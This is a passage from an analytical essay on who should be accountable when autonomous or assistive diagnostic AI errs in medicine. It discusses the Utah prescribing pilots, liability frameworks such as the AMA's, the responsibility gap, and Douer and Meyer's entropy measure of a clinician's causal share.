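Tests with less tidy information have given mixed results. The same commenter cites a study of 2,400 real patients in which language models did far worse when they had to gather the information themselves, though those models are now old. In an Oxford study, AI made substantially worse diagnoses when laypeople described a case to it than when it received the written case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that these laypeople were relaying someone else's symptoms. They say an actual patient would not make the mistake of one participant, who reported "the worst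 headache" of a person's life as a "bad headache". Their objection is reasonable, but it does not show that patients describe their own symptoms well.

Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that, in a test using information from real emergency patients, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. This lead of 12 percentage points is much smaller than the 33 points in Microsoft's simulated emergency cases. The two studies used different models and methods, so the messier information from real patients may not be why the lead was smaller.

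### Systems that already work alone

Some AI systems already have permission to act without a clinician. In January 2026, Utah allowed Doctronic to renew prescriptions by chatbot under the state's "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials waive laws for companies with promising technology. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medicines and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors.

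Renewing a prescription requires little diagnosis, because a doctor has already identified the condition, but the software still has to detect if something has changed. The plan announced at the launch was for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software acted alone. In July 2026 they were still reviewing every order, though Doctronic expected this to stop soon. The company also said at the launch that it had bought malpractice insurance covering the AI itself.

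*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news. In March, 11 board members asked the state to halt it because they believed automatic renewal could be dangerous for drugs with side effects or interactions. The members had no say in the decision, and none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. The state refused to halt it.

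A second company, Nolla Health, began issuing new acne prescriptions in Utah in October 2026. This is closer to diagnosis, since the software must first determine that the patient has acne rather than, say, rosacea. It can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes two further pilots, by Legion and August AI.

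Loosening review in stages is sensible, but a few hundred patients are too few to reveal rare errors. If reviewers find no serious mistakes in n patients, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for prescriptions of acne cream but would be alarming for blood thinners.

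In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to look for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist. No eye doctor needs to look at the images first. In a trial of 900 participants that Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, the software detected about 87% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 91% of those without it.

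The system's maker, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for wrong readings when a clinic uses the system according to its label. This covers a patient whose disease the software misses. It would not cover a patient whom the label excludes, such as someone already diagnosed with retinopathy. It also would not cover a patient whom the software correctly refers if the clinic never books the appointment.

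### Better scores and better health

The most important reply to Emanuel and his co-authors comes from Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco. He argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that their evidence shows little about patients' health. Researchers have traditionally judged the quality of care by its structures (such as staff and equipment), its processes (what clinicians do) and its outcomes (what happens to patients). Decades of attempts to improve care have shown that better scores on processes do not always lead to better outcomes. Ranji points out that many of the studies in which AI beats physicians measure processes, such as choosing tests or making diagnoses.

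As an example, Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics. A decision aid based on a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but it did not reduce treatment failure, the trial's main outcome. Emanuel could fairly reply that the trial tested clinicians working with AI, an arrangement he expects to disappoint. The trial still supports Ranji's more general warning about measuring processes.

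How well diagnostic accuracy predicts benefit to the patient depends on the disease. It is a good guide for a blocked coronary artery, because a faster correct diagnosis leads to treatment that saves heart muscle. But finding a small thyroid cancer that would never have caused symptoms may only expose the patient to surgery. A trial of autonomous diagnosis would have to follow patients long enough to tell these cases apart, and would ideally compare AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together.

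Emanuel accepts that such trials are needed. He told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding them back. If he is right, liability rules would have to be settled first, at least for the trials, because hospitals can hardly test a system on patients until they know who will be liable for its errors.

Defenders of autonomy can also ask the other side for the same proof of better outcomes, which nobody required before making a clinician's review the default. In their reply to Wachter, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an estimate that US doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. They compare keeping physicians in the loop to keeping people at the wheel of cars with automatic safety features, which they say kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. The comparison also supports Ranji's argument, because Waymo's record comes from real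 roads, and most of the systems discussed in the *JAMA* paper have no comparable record.

### Whether a company can answer to a patient

Even if future evidence on outcomes favoured the software, some people would still doubt that a company can answer to a patient as a doctor can. The maker of LumineticsCore, like the maker of an ECG aid, may know how often its product misses disease without being able to explain why it missed the disease in a particular patient. A company can also go bankrupt or write its terms of use to avoid blame.

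The difference between doctors and automated systems is limited here. A radiologist who overlooked a tumour often cannot explain the mistake either, beyond admitting to not having seen it. The best reason for holding a clinician answerable is that the clinician knows why the patient received a particular decision, and that reason does not apply when no clinician was involved. A radiologist can still apologise sincerely, which matters to many patients, but someone from the company can at least meet the patient and investigate what happened.

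Insurance and licensing already make organisations answer for medical errors. A laboratory that mixes up samples, for example, can be sued and lose its licence. An insurer that covers a diagnostic system has reason to study the system's error rate and charge more if the rate is high. A company can also correct a fault in its system for all its patients at once, whereas a doctor who learns from a mistake improves only their own practice.

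So far, makers of autonomous systems face only part of this discipline. Utah waived its licensing laws to let Doctronic operate, so the company has no medical licence to lose, though it has insurance and the state could end the pilot. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News.

Insurance also works only when patients make claims, and patients whom the software wrongly reassures may have as little reason to claim as to appeal. To take responsibility for these patients, the software's maker would have to find them, for instance by paying specialists to re-examine a random sample of the people its system had cleared. The maker would need help from the clinics, which hold the records and know which patients came back.

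## The case for dividing responsibility by control

Makers and clinics each have information that the other needs to explain and prevent an aid's mistakes. Under the third view of accountability, each party should therefore answer for the risks it can best see and prevent. Makers would answer for how the software performs, hospitals for how they install and run it, and clinicians for what they do with its output.

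In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, since that gives them a reason to do so. In a hospital, this is often someone who never meets the patient. Suppose laboratory results sometimes fail to reach a hospital's diagnostic software. Doctors could check the software's inputs against the laboratory's records, but at two minutes per patient, checking 30,000 patients a year would take 1,000 hours. The hospital's computer staff would probably need a week to write an alert for missing results. If the law made the doctors pay for these errors, the hospital would have little reason to write the alert, and the doctors would rarely have time to check.

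### One missed heart attack with three possible causes

In the earlier case of the woman with a closed artery whose doctor diagnosed acid reflux, suppose the emergency department used software that combined her ECG and troponin results and rated her risk as low. That rating could have had quite different causes.

The error may come from the model. Perhaps its maker trained it mostly on men's ECGs, and it misses this pattern in women. Her doctor could not discover that from one patient, and the hospital might need years of cases to notice. The maker could have found the weakness before selling the product by testing it on women separately, so the maker should answer for it.

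Or the model may be sound and the fault may be in the hospital's data feed. Since the hospital changed its laboratory system last month, second troponin results have not reached the software, which keeps using the normal result from the patient's arrival. The hospital made the change and could have tested it. The maker may share responsibility, though, because it could have designed the software to withhold a rating when a result is out of date.

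In the last version, the model and the feed both work. The software rates the patient's risk as low based on her early results, but then her pain returns and she turns grey and sweaty. A nurse tells the doctor, who glances at the rating and sends the patient home. The doctor should answer for this error because looking at the patient would have helped, while better software or a better feed might not have.

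Real cases can combine these causes. In the economics working paper *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) argues that when causes are joint, the useful measure is each party's "marginal responsibility", roughly how much that party's conduct added to the harm, rather than a label that picks out one cause. Suppose the feed was broken and the doctor also ignored the nurse, which together made the chance of missing the heart attack 60%. A working feed alone would have cut that chance to 20%, a reduction of 40 percentage points, and an attentive doctor alone would have cut it to 10%, a reduction of 50. The reductions add up to 90 points, more than the whole risk, because either precaution would have prevented many of the same misses. A court could scale them to shares of 44% for the feed and 56% for the doctor, but the arithmetic does not show that this split is fair.

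### The responsibility gap

Dividing responsibility by control assumes that somebody had control. The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned this assumption in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Blame usually requires foresight and control. An operator who misuses a crane meets both conditions, and so does a manufacturer whose crane collapses in normal use. But the behaviour of a machine that learns depends partly on what it has encountered since it left the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias argues that if such a machine causes harm, nobody had the control that blame requires. Society must then either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

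Few diagnostic aids fit this description exactly. Makers generally stop training a model before selling it and update it by releasing new versions, so it does not learn from one patient to the next. Such a model can still fail in ways its maker did not foresee, but those failures may still have been foreseeable. The maker in the example could have discovered the problem simply by testing its software on women.

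Some critics deny that there is a responsibility gap, because people choose to rely on these tools. They argue that whoever chose to rely on the aid answers for a missed diagnosis, just as a dog's owner answers for a bite even if nobody could have predicted it. On this view, anyone who treats the absence of a Queen of Hearts alarm as proof of safety has accepted that the tool will miss about half of closed arteries.

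Defenders of the gap can reply that the choice must be real. A doctor cannot choose to accept a risk that the maker has not disclosed, or decline one that the hospital imposes. Accepting a reasonable risk also does not make someone blameworthy whenever harm results. A surgeon who performs a sensible operation with a 2% risk of death is not at fault for every death, but still owes the family an explanation.

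I think the objection is right about explanation and compensation, since the party that chose to rely on the aid can provide both even when nobody deserves blame.

 That party is often the hospital committee that bought the aid, and not the doctor on shift.

### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when control is unclear, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

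One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. A doctor is in much the same position when a screen shows a low risk rating but doesn't show that a troponin result is missing.

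Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, apply a similar idea to legal liability. They compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws heat away from a component, because the clinician draws liability away from people whose earlier decisions contributed to the harm. Their team ran mock consultations in which experienced clinicians from Britain's National Health Service decided whether to move a patient to insulin or whether to advise a caesarean. Actors played the patients, and researchers simulated six kinds of AI support. Both the clinicians and the actors expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened.

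Their expectation does not prove what a court would do, and the project's funder, the MPS Foundation, has ties to an organisation that defends doctors against claims. But the expectation matters even if it is wrong. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians may switch off tools they find burdensome or unfit for use, in which case patients would lose the benefit of the good ones too.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a broader critique published in *The BMJ* in May, argues that requiring a clinician's approval shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such approval. The approach comes from engineering and lets health services adopt AI quickly while appearing to keep it safe. It works only if clinicians who are already short of time can care for patients and reliably correct the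 errors of opaque software, an assumption the article calls "fragile".

The critique gives a reason not to let a maker offer the clinician's signature as its main safety measure. It does not show that review is useless, since a clinician's review may catch some errors and still be a poor substitute for testing the product properly.

### What counts as control

If a signature is not enough, what would be? Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep such control without agreeing on what it was. The two philosophers propose two conditions:

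- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Chest-pain software fails the tracking condition if it keeps rating patients on outdated test results, because its output no longer responds to facts its users care about. It fails the tracing condition if the engineers who know its weaknesses think safety is the hospital's concern, while the doctors who accept responsibility don't know those weaknesses.

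Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. A retinal screening system that works alone could meet the tracing condition if a medical director knows how often it misses disease, audits its results and accepts responsibility for using it. Approval by a doctor who doesn't understand the outputs could not meet that condition, which is close to Parsons and Rodman's point that owning a decision requires reasoning about it.

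The account is better at identifying bad arrangements than at dividing liability. Tracing requires at least one suitable person, but it does not determine what the others owe or whether that person's employer should pay.

### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has tried to turn division by control into policy. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) dates the AMA's framework to 29 October 2026. The framework assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they do not control much of the technology's development and deployment.

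In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to put this into effect. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA wants physicians protected when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Patients would seek compensation from the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly the health system, instead of bringing a malpractice claim against the doctor. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA's example is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which a physician may have no way to check.

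The AMA's proposed protection would be worth little if makers could define use "as intended" so narrowly that doctors rarely qualified. A maker that tells clinicians in its terms of use not to rely on a result alone could argue that any doctor who failed to catch an error had not used the product as intended. In an Alabama wrongful-death case, for instance, a developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors.

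Contracts can also undo a division of responsibility after a court has made it. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the AMA's framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, under which one party agrees to cover another's losses. Suppose a court assigns 60% of a $1 million award to the maker, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the doctor. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the maker, it pays the maker's share as well as its own, $900,000 in total. The maker, the only party that can fix the fault, then has less reason to do so.

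### When the clinician has to use the aid

The AMA's position is firmest on compulsory use. Under an earlier policy, which Nashville Medical News quotes, whoever mandates the use of AI "must be assigned all applicable liability". The November policy applies this rule to hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors that require a specific product.

Such a rule is reasonable because a doctor who cannot decline a tool has not chosen its risks. But the word "all" may go too far. Doctors whose hospital requires them to consult chest-pain software can still look at a patient who has turned grey. The rule fits the principle of control if "applicable" covers only harm that results from the requirement, but if it covers every error made while the software was running, it also excuses doctors for errors within their control.

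It is also unclear when use counts as compulsory. The endocrinologist in the *BMJ* article may be free to reject the software's warning about a thyroid nodule, but has to document and justify doing so. A hospital without a formal mandate could still make disagreement so slow that hardly anyone disagrees. A workable law would have to account for how much time and freedom clinicians have in practice.

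### The AMA's interest

The AMA represents physicians, who would pay less under its proposals. MedTech Dive reported that, under an earlier set of policies, the association would campaign for developers, not physicians, to be accountable when problems arise from AI. The AMA also wants doctors to keep authority over the technology, and its June 2026 policies describe AI as an assistive tool that should remain under physicians' oversight. "Physicians have to be in the loop," its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios.

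These positions are in tension. If doctors are an essential safeguard for patients, they should presumably be held responsible when that safeguard fails. The AMA can reply that doctors control the decision about the patient but not the software, so they can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a nurse's warning but not for a hidden fault in the model. That reply is sound, but it weakens the claim that a doctor's oversight protects patients from such faults.

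Physicians' organisations do not all agree on who should be liable when doctors use AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, issued principles that the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld criticised for making the physician solely liable. Law360 reports that Ehrenfeld argued for "shared liability". But one speaker on an AMA panel said physicians who use AI should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics.

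### Hospitals, device makers and AI laboratories

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because opaque systems make flaws hard to identify. That opacity is a better reason to make developers and vendors responsible for repairing the software than for monitoring it. A hospital can count the patients who return with a heart attack after a low risk rating without knowing how the model works, while the maker needs the hospital's help to count them.

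AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Sparing low-risk products is reasonable, but some risks only become apparent through monitoring. The FDA also could not settle the matter alone, because it oversees only software that counts as a medical device. Toro-Tobon points out that hospitals often build their own risk scores for emergency departments, and that these are often unregulated. A hospital that builds its own score is also the maker, and should be accountable in both roles.

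Hospitals are in a separate dispute with the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models. It concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, describing a "standoff" over "who's going to be responsible and control the agents". The coalition's members include health systems and technology companies. Hospitals fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. Anderson said the healthcare provider is now the liable party in most US states.

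Anderson named no hospitals or laboratories, so it is hard to tell how widespread the standoff is. Both sides would have a case, since a laboratory that sells a general-purpose model may not know which patients a hospital will use it on, and the hospital cannot inspect or retrain the model. Anderson sees a possible way forward in shared liability, which he said Utah was considering, and in Doctronic's decision to buy malpractice insurance. He expects more technology companies to accept a share of liability, particularly for systems that work partly on their own.

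### Whether shared responsibility becomes nobody's

Doctors, hospitals and manufacturers can each find a reason to blame someone else. Medical Brief's *Potential of medical liability pitfalls with increasing AI use* reports that experts warn of a legally complex "blame game" over medical failings. An injured patient could face lawyers for all three parties, each with evidence that the other two were at fault.

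Sharing responsibility can also let more errors reach patients. Suppose the maker, the hospital and the doctor each independently catch half of all dangerous errors, so that one in eight reaches a patient. If the hospital and the doctor relax because they trust the others, and each catches only one in ten, about 40% get through. One careful party working alone would miss 50%, so three parties who rely on one another may protect patients little better than one.

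Assigning responsibilities clearly in advance would reduce this danger. The AMA advises health systems to establish executive accountability for AI, so that a senior person answers for how the organisation uses it. That person could name who checks the data feed and who reviews missed diagnoses, and confirm that each has time to do it.

Patients also need not wait for compensation while the parties dispute their shares of responsibility. A law could require the hospital to pay the patient first and then let it recover those shares from the maker or the doctor. The clinician who saw the patient would explain what happened. The hospital would bear the loss if the maker went bankrupt, so it would have a reason to buy from well-insured companies.

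Dividing responsibility this way requires a reliable record of which version of the software ran, what data it received, what it displayed and what the clinician did next. Without one, nobody can tell whether an error came from the model or from the data it received. Chan warns that developers can design the record on which their own liability will later depend. For example, software might log a result as "reviewed by physician" whenever someone opens the page, which would favor its maker in a dispute over liability. Hospitals and regulators therefore need a say in what the software records.

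With these safeguards, shared responsibility need not become nobody's. But dividing responsibility requires more information than holding one party answerable, and most of the proposals for doing it come from groups that would gain from them. Whether it would serve patients better than the other two views depends on several questions of fact:

- How much of a diagnosis does the clinician still determine when an aid contributes to it?
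- How often do clinicians catch an aid's mistakes, and how often do they overrule it when it is right?
- Do clinicians lose skill or vigilance as they get used to working with an aid?
- Can an aid tell when a patient's account is false or incomplete?
- What must a clinician know about the patient and the aid to take over when the aid fails?
- Which ways of dividing the work produce better diagnoses than a clinician or an aid alone?
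- Do liability rules lead people to prevent errors, or mainly to protect themselves?

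## How much of the diagnosis is the clinician's own

A signature shows who approved a diagnosis, but not how much of it came from that person. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), by Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to measure the human's share. Their example was autonomous weapons. Governments had promised to keep a human in charge of these, and Douer and Meyer wanted to know how much that human would really determine. The same calculation works for a clinician using a diagnostic aid. It covers only causal responsibility and does not settle who had the job, who deserves blame or who should pay.

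### Measuring the share

The measure uses entropy, which in information theory means how unpredictable something is. Suppose a radiologist reads scans and either calls disease or does not. If she calls disease on every scan, anyone can predict her next call, so the entropy is zero. If she calls it on half of them in no visible order, the entropy is one bit, the same as for a coin toss and the most that a yes-or-no decision can have. If she calls disease in a fraction p of cases, the entropy is

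H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Now suppose that someone trying to predict her calls can look at the aid's output first. If she always follows the aid, no uncertainty remains. If her calls have no connection with the aid's output, looking at it does not help. Her responsibility is the fraction of the uncertainty that remains:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the clinician's decision, Y is the aid's output, and H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains in her decision once the output is known. The result runs from 0, when the output determines her decision, to 1, when the two are independent.

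For example, suppose the aid flags 200 of 1,000 scans. The radiologist diagnoses disease in 180 of the flagged scans and in 20 of the other 800.

1. She calls disease in 200 of the 1,000 scans, so p is 0.2 and H(X) is 0.722 bits.
2. Among flagged scans she calls disease 90% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. Among the rest she calls it 2.5% of the time, which gives 0.169 bits.
3. A fifth of the scans are flagged, so H(X|Y) = 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.169 = 0.229 bits.
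4. Her responsibility is 0.229 / 0.722, or about 32%.

A colleague who reads the same scans diagnoses disease in 198 of the flagged ones and 2 of the others. H(X) is still 0.722 bits, but the two entropies in the second step fall to 0.081 bits for the flagged scans and 0.025 bits for the others. H(X|Y) is then 0.036 bits, and the colleague's responsibility is about 5%.

There is a second way to get the numerator, which is to take the joint entropy of decision and output, H(X,Y), and subtract H(Y). For the first radiologist that is 0.951 − 0.722 = 0.229 again. (The formula printed by Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, subtracts H(X) instead, which is a misprint.)

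The first radiologist disagreed with the aid on only 40 scans, or 4%, yet her share is 32%. Most diagnoses were "no disease", so there was little uncertainty to begin with, and her 40 disagreements account for a good part of that uncertainty. A hospital whose doctors accept 96% of an aid's outputs therefore cannot conclude that the doctors contribute only 4% of the diagnosis.

### What a rational clinician would contribute

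Predicting someone's share before they start work requires knowing how good they and the aid are at the task. Douer and Meyer measure this with detection sensitivity, a standard measure written d′. Suppose a reader scores every scan for how strongly it suggests disease. Diseased patients score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader's d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. A reader with a d′ of zero is guessing. With a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold, a reader catches 69% of disease and raises a false alarm on 31% of healthy patients. With a d′ of 2.3, the figures are 87% and 13%.

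Sensitivity, measured by d′, is different from the threshold for calling disease. A nervous reader who calls disease more readily can catch more of it but will also raise more false alarms, and d′ stays the same.

The model then assumes a perfectly rational person who knows the aid's error rates and weights its output accordingly. This person relies more on the better source. If the person and the aid have the same high sensitivity, the person's share is between 40% and 60%. Once the aid is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the share drops below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero.

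A clinician who contributes little to a diagnosis is not necessarily lazy. As aids improve, even an ideal clinician will determine less of the diagnosis if they have no information that the aid lacks. This is a problem for anyone who wants clinicians both to use the best available aid and to remain the main authors of their diagnoses.

The person's share of causal responsibility in the model is also the same whether they must approve each output or can only veto it, provided there is time to do either, because the share depends on the information they add. By this measure, requiring clinicians to approve every output gives them no more causal responsibility than allowing them to object, unless the requirement makes them look more carefully.

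### What people actually contributed

Real people may not weigh an aid's output rationally, so Douer and Meyer tested the predictions on 60 students. In a simulated factory inspection, the students judged from the height of a rectangle on a screen whether an item was intact or defective. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped. A light showed a classification system's output, red for defective and green for intact. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

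Half the students saw rectangles that overlapped heavily, which gave them a d′ of 1, and the rest had an easier task, with a d′ of 2.3. Each student did 100 trials with a weak system (d′ of 1) and 100 with a strong one (d′ of 2.3), and the first 50 trials with each were mainly for learning. The researchers compared each group's actual share of the decisions with the rational share.

| Student | System | Share in theory | Actual share | Best possible d′ for the pair | Actual d′ of the pair |
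|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The theory fit the results well except when a weak student worked with a strong system. Those students should have determined 12% of the outcome but determined 46%. Their extra input made the results worse, with a d′ of 2.0 for student and system together and 2.3 for the system alone. At a neutral threshold, these students would have made about 13 errors per 100 items instead of about 16 if they had followed the system alone.

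Douer and Meyer's explanation is that the weak students overestimated themselves. The students' ratings partly support this. On a seven-point scale, the weak group rated their ability at 4.5 on average, while students as a whole rated the equally accurate weak system at only 3.9. Students could tell that the strong system was better, and rated it 5.4, but apparently this wasn't enough to make them give it the right weight.

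By contrast, the strong students working with the strong system reached a d′ of 2.6, higher than either had alone, even though these students also relied on the system less than they should have. A person who is about as good as the aid and notices different things can improve the result while contributing more than half of it.

Students' ratings of their own contribution also tracked their actual share fairly well, but depended more on how good they thought the system was. If clinicians are similar, an aid's reputation could make them feel less responsible for a diagnosis, however much they contributed. Students still assigned the human some responsibility. When asked whether a human aided by the strong system remains responsible for the classification, the weak group gave an average of 4.3 out of 7.

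### How the aid's threshold changes the share

In a second experiment, 30 students with a d′ of 1 used two systems that were equally sensitive but had different thresholds. One had a threshold that suited the students' payoffs. The other had a threshold so low that it gave a red light for 99.6% of defective items but also for 65% of intact ones.

With the matching threshold, the theory predicted that the students' share would be 12%, but it was 43%, much as in the first experiment. With the cautious system, the theory predicted 73% and the actual share was 85%. The cautious system was no worse at telling items apart, but only about half of its red lights were right, so the students had to work out for themselves which ones were wrong.

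Makers of diagnostic aids often set cautious thresholds, so that the aid flags doubtful cases, because they have more to fear from a missed cancer than from an unnecessary scan. The threshold affects how much of the diagnosis is left to the clinician, so a hospital that moves it can change its doctors' causal share in a diagnosis without changing their duties.

With the cautious system, the students responded to red lights almost perfectly, but they kept rejecting many items after a green light, even though green lights were right 99% of the time. A doctor who did the same would order tests for patients a very cautious aid had already cleared.

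The participants were students, mostly of engineering, who judged rectangles. Two-fifths of the items were defective, a far higher proportion than that of heart attacks among patients with chest pain. The students also learned after each trial whether they had been right, whereas doctors may not find out for months, if ever. The experiments are good evidence that the measure can describe behaviour in a simple task, but weak evidence of what share a physician would take.

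### A large share can be a bad one

The measure counts any input from the clinician that the aid's output does not predict, whether or not it helps. A doctor who ignored the aid and diagnosed disease at random would score 100%. The radiologist who departed from the aid on 40 of 1,000 scans has a responsibility of 32% whether she removed 40 errors, because the aid was wrong on all 40, or added 40, because it was right on all of them.

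So a hospital should want to know whether its clinicians' input carries information that the aid lacks, rather than try to maximise their share. Researchers have begun to study that question with medical data, but nobody seems to have calculated Douer and Meyer's ratio for practising clinicians.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) is the closest medical study. It examines physicians' decisions to admit or send home emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard risk score for these patients uses nine facts and is arguably more accurate than the physicians. The researchers paired patients whose nine facts were nearly identical, then randomly swapped the physicians' decisions within pairs, many times over. If the physicians had used only the nine facts, the swapped decisions should have matched what patients turned out to need about as well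 as the real ones did. The real decisions matched better, so the physicians were using information that the score leaves out.

This is a good reason not to drop the physician merely because the score is more accurate. But it does not show that physicians would keep using their own information in practice, since they may start deferring to the score. A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), points out that physicians can add information on average while the data still do not reliably show which patients most need a physician's assessment. Testing many small groups to find those patients will produce some apparent benefits by chance.

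In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how much a clinician's judgment could add to an aid's output. They estimate how good decisions could be if someone made the best possible use of both, then subtract how good they could be with the aid's output alone. A doctor who diagnosed disease at random would add nothing on this measure. The same method can measure what the aid adds to the clinician's judgment, and they demonstrate the method on chest X-rays. The result is the most that a clinician could add, and a badly run department may get much less.

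### Judging a single diagnosis

A patient who sues is concerned with one diagnosis, and an average over 1,000 cases cannot show how much of that diagnosis was the clinician's own. The first radiologist's 40 departures, for example, might all come from 100 difficult scans. Her share would then be large for those patients and zero for the other 900.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two measures of human responsibility for a single event: the person's share of the information behind the decision, and how reasonable the decision was. In their worked example, recast here as a case of chest pain, one patient in five has a closed artery, and the aid raises an alarm. Based on the alarm alone, the chance of a closed artery is about 72%. Based on the doctor's own findings alone, it is 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%.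 The doctor dismisses the alarm, and the artery turns out to be closed.

The combined estimate is much closer to the doctor's than to the aid's, so the doctor supplied 79% of the information. To judge the decision, Douer and Meyer give each correct answer 10 points, a false alarm −10 and a miss −20. Dismissing the alarm has an expected value of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6, and acting on it has an expected value of −8.4. The doctor was mostly causally responsible for the outcome, but dismissing the alarm was a fully reasonable decision that happened to turn out badly.

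That verdict depends on the points. With the other values unchanged, acting on the alarm is the better choice if a miss is more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm. Many patients would consider a missed heart attack worse than that, and by that standard the same doctor with the same findings should have acted. A court would also struggle to establish that the findings implied 1% and not 10%, especially when the doctor is reconstructing them after the patient has come to harm.

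Still, separating a clinician's causal share of a diagnosis from blame is useful, because the size of the share does not determine whether the clinician is to blame. A doctor who approves an aid's error without looking at the scan contributes almost nothing to the diagnosis, and that may be what the doctor did wrong. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tries to measure blameworthiness itself, using a causal model of the decision that also accounts for the burden of deciding differently.

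### The clinician who rarely disagrees

The radiologist with a 5% share formally decides 1,000 cases and departs from the aid in four. These figures do not show that the aid makes the diagnoses and the radiologist only signs them.

One radiologist might study every scan, reach a view and then find that the aid's output matches it. Another might glance at the output and sign. Both could end up with the same counts, 198 and 2. The formula credits the aid with everything its output predicts, including diagnoses the radiologist would have made without it. Reversing the calculation, to measure how much of the aid's output remains unpredictable from the radiologist's decisions, gives the aid a share of 5% too. The other 95% is agreement, and the counts do not show who would have reached the same diagnosis alone, so the radiologist's 5% is best read as a minimum.

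Agreement of this kind is especially likely when the clinician and the aid look at the same image. Douer and Meyer's predictions assume that the two observe unrelated features, which is closer to the case of an emergency doctor who has talked to and examined the patient while the software has read only her ECG. Douer and Meyer conclude that people have a significant share only when they add something the system lacks, such as an independent source of information. A hospital that wants its clinicians to determine more of the diagnosis, without making it worse, should therefore give them time with the patient before adding another checkbox.

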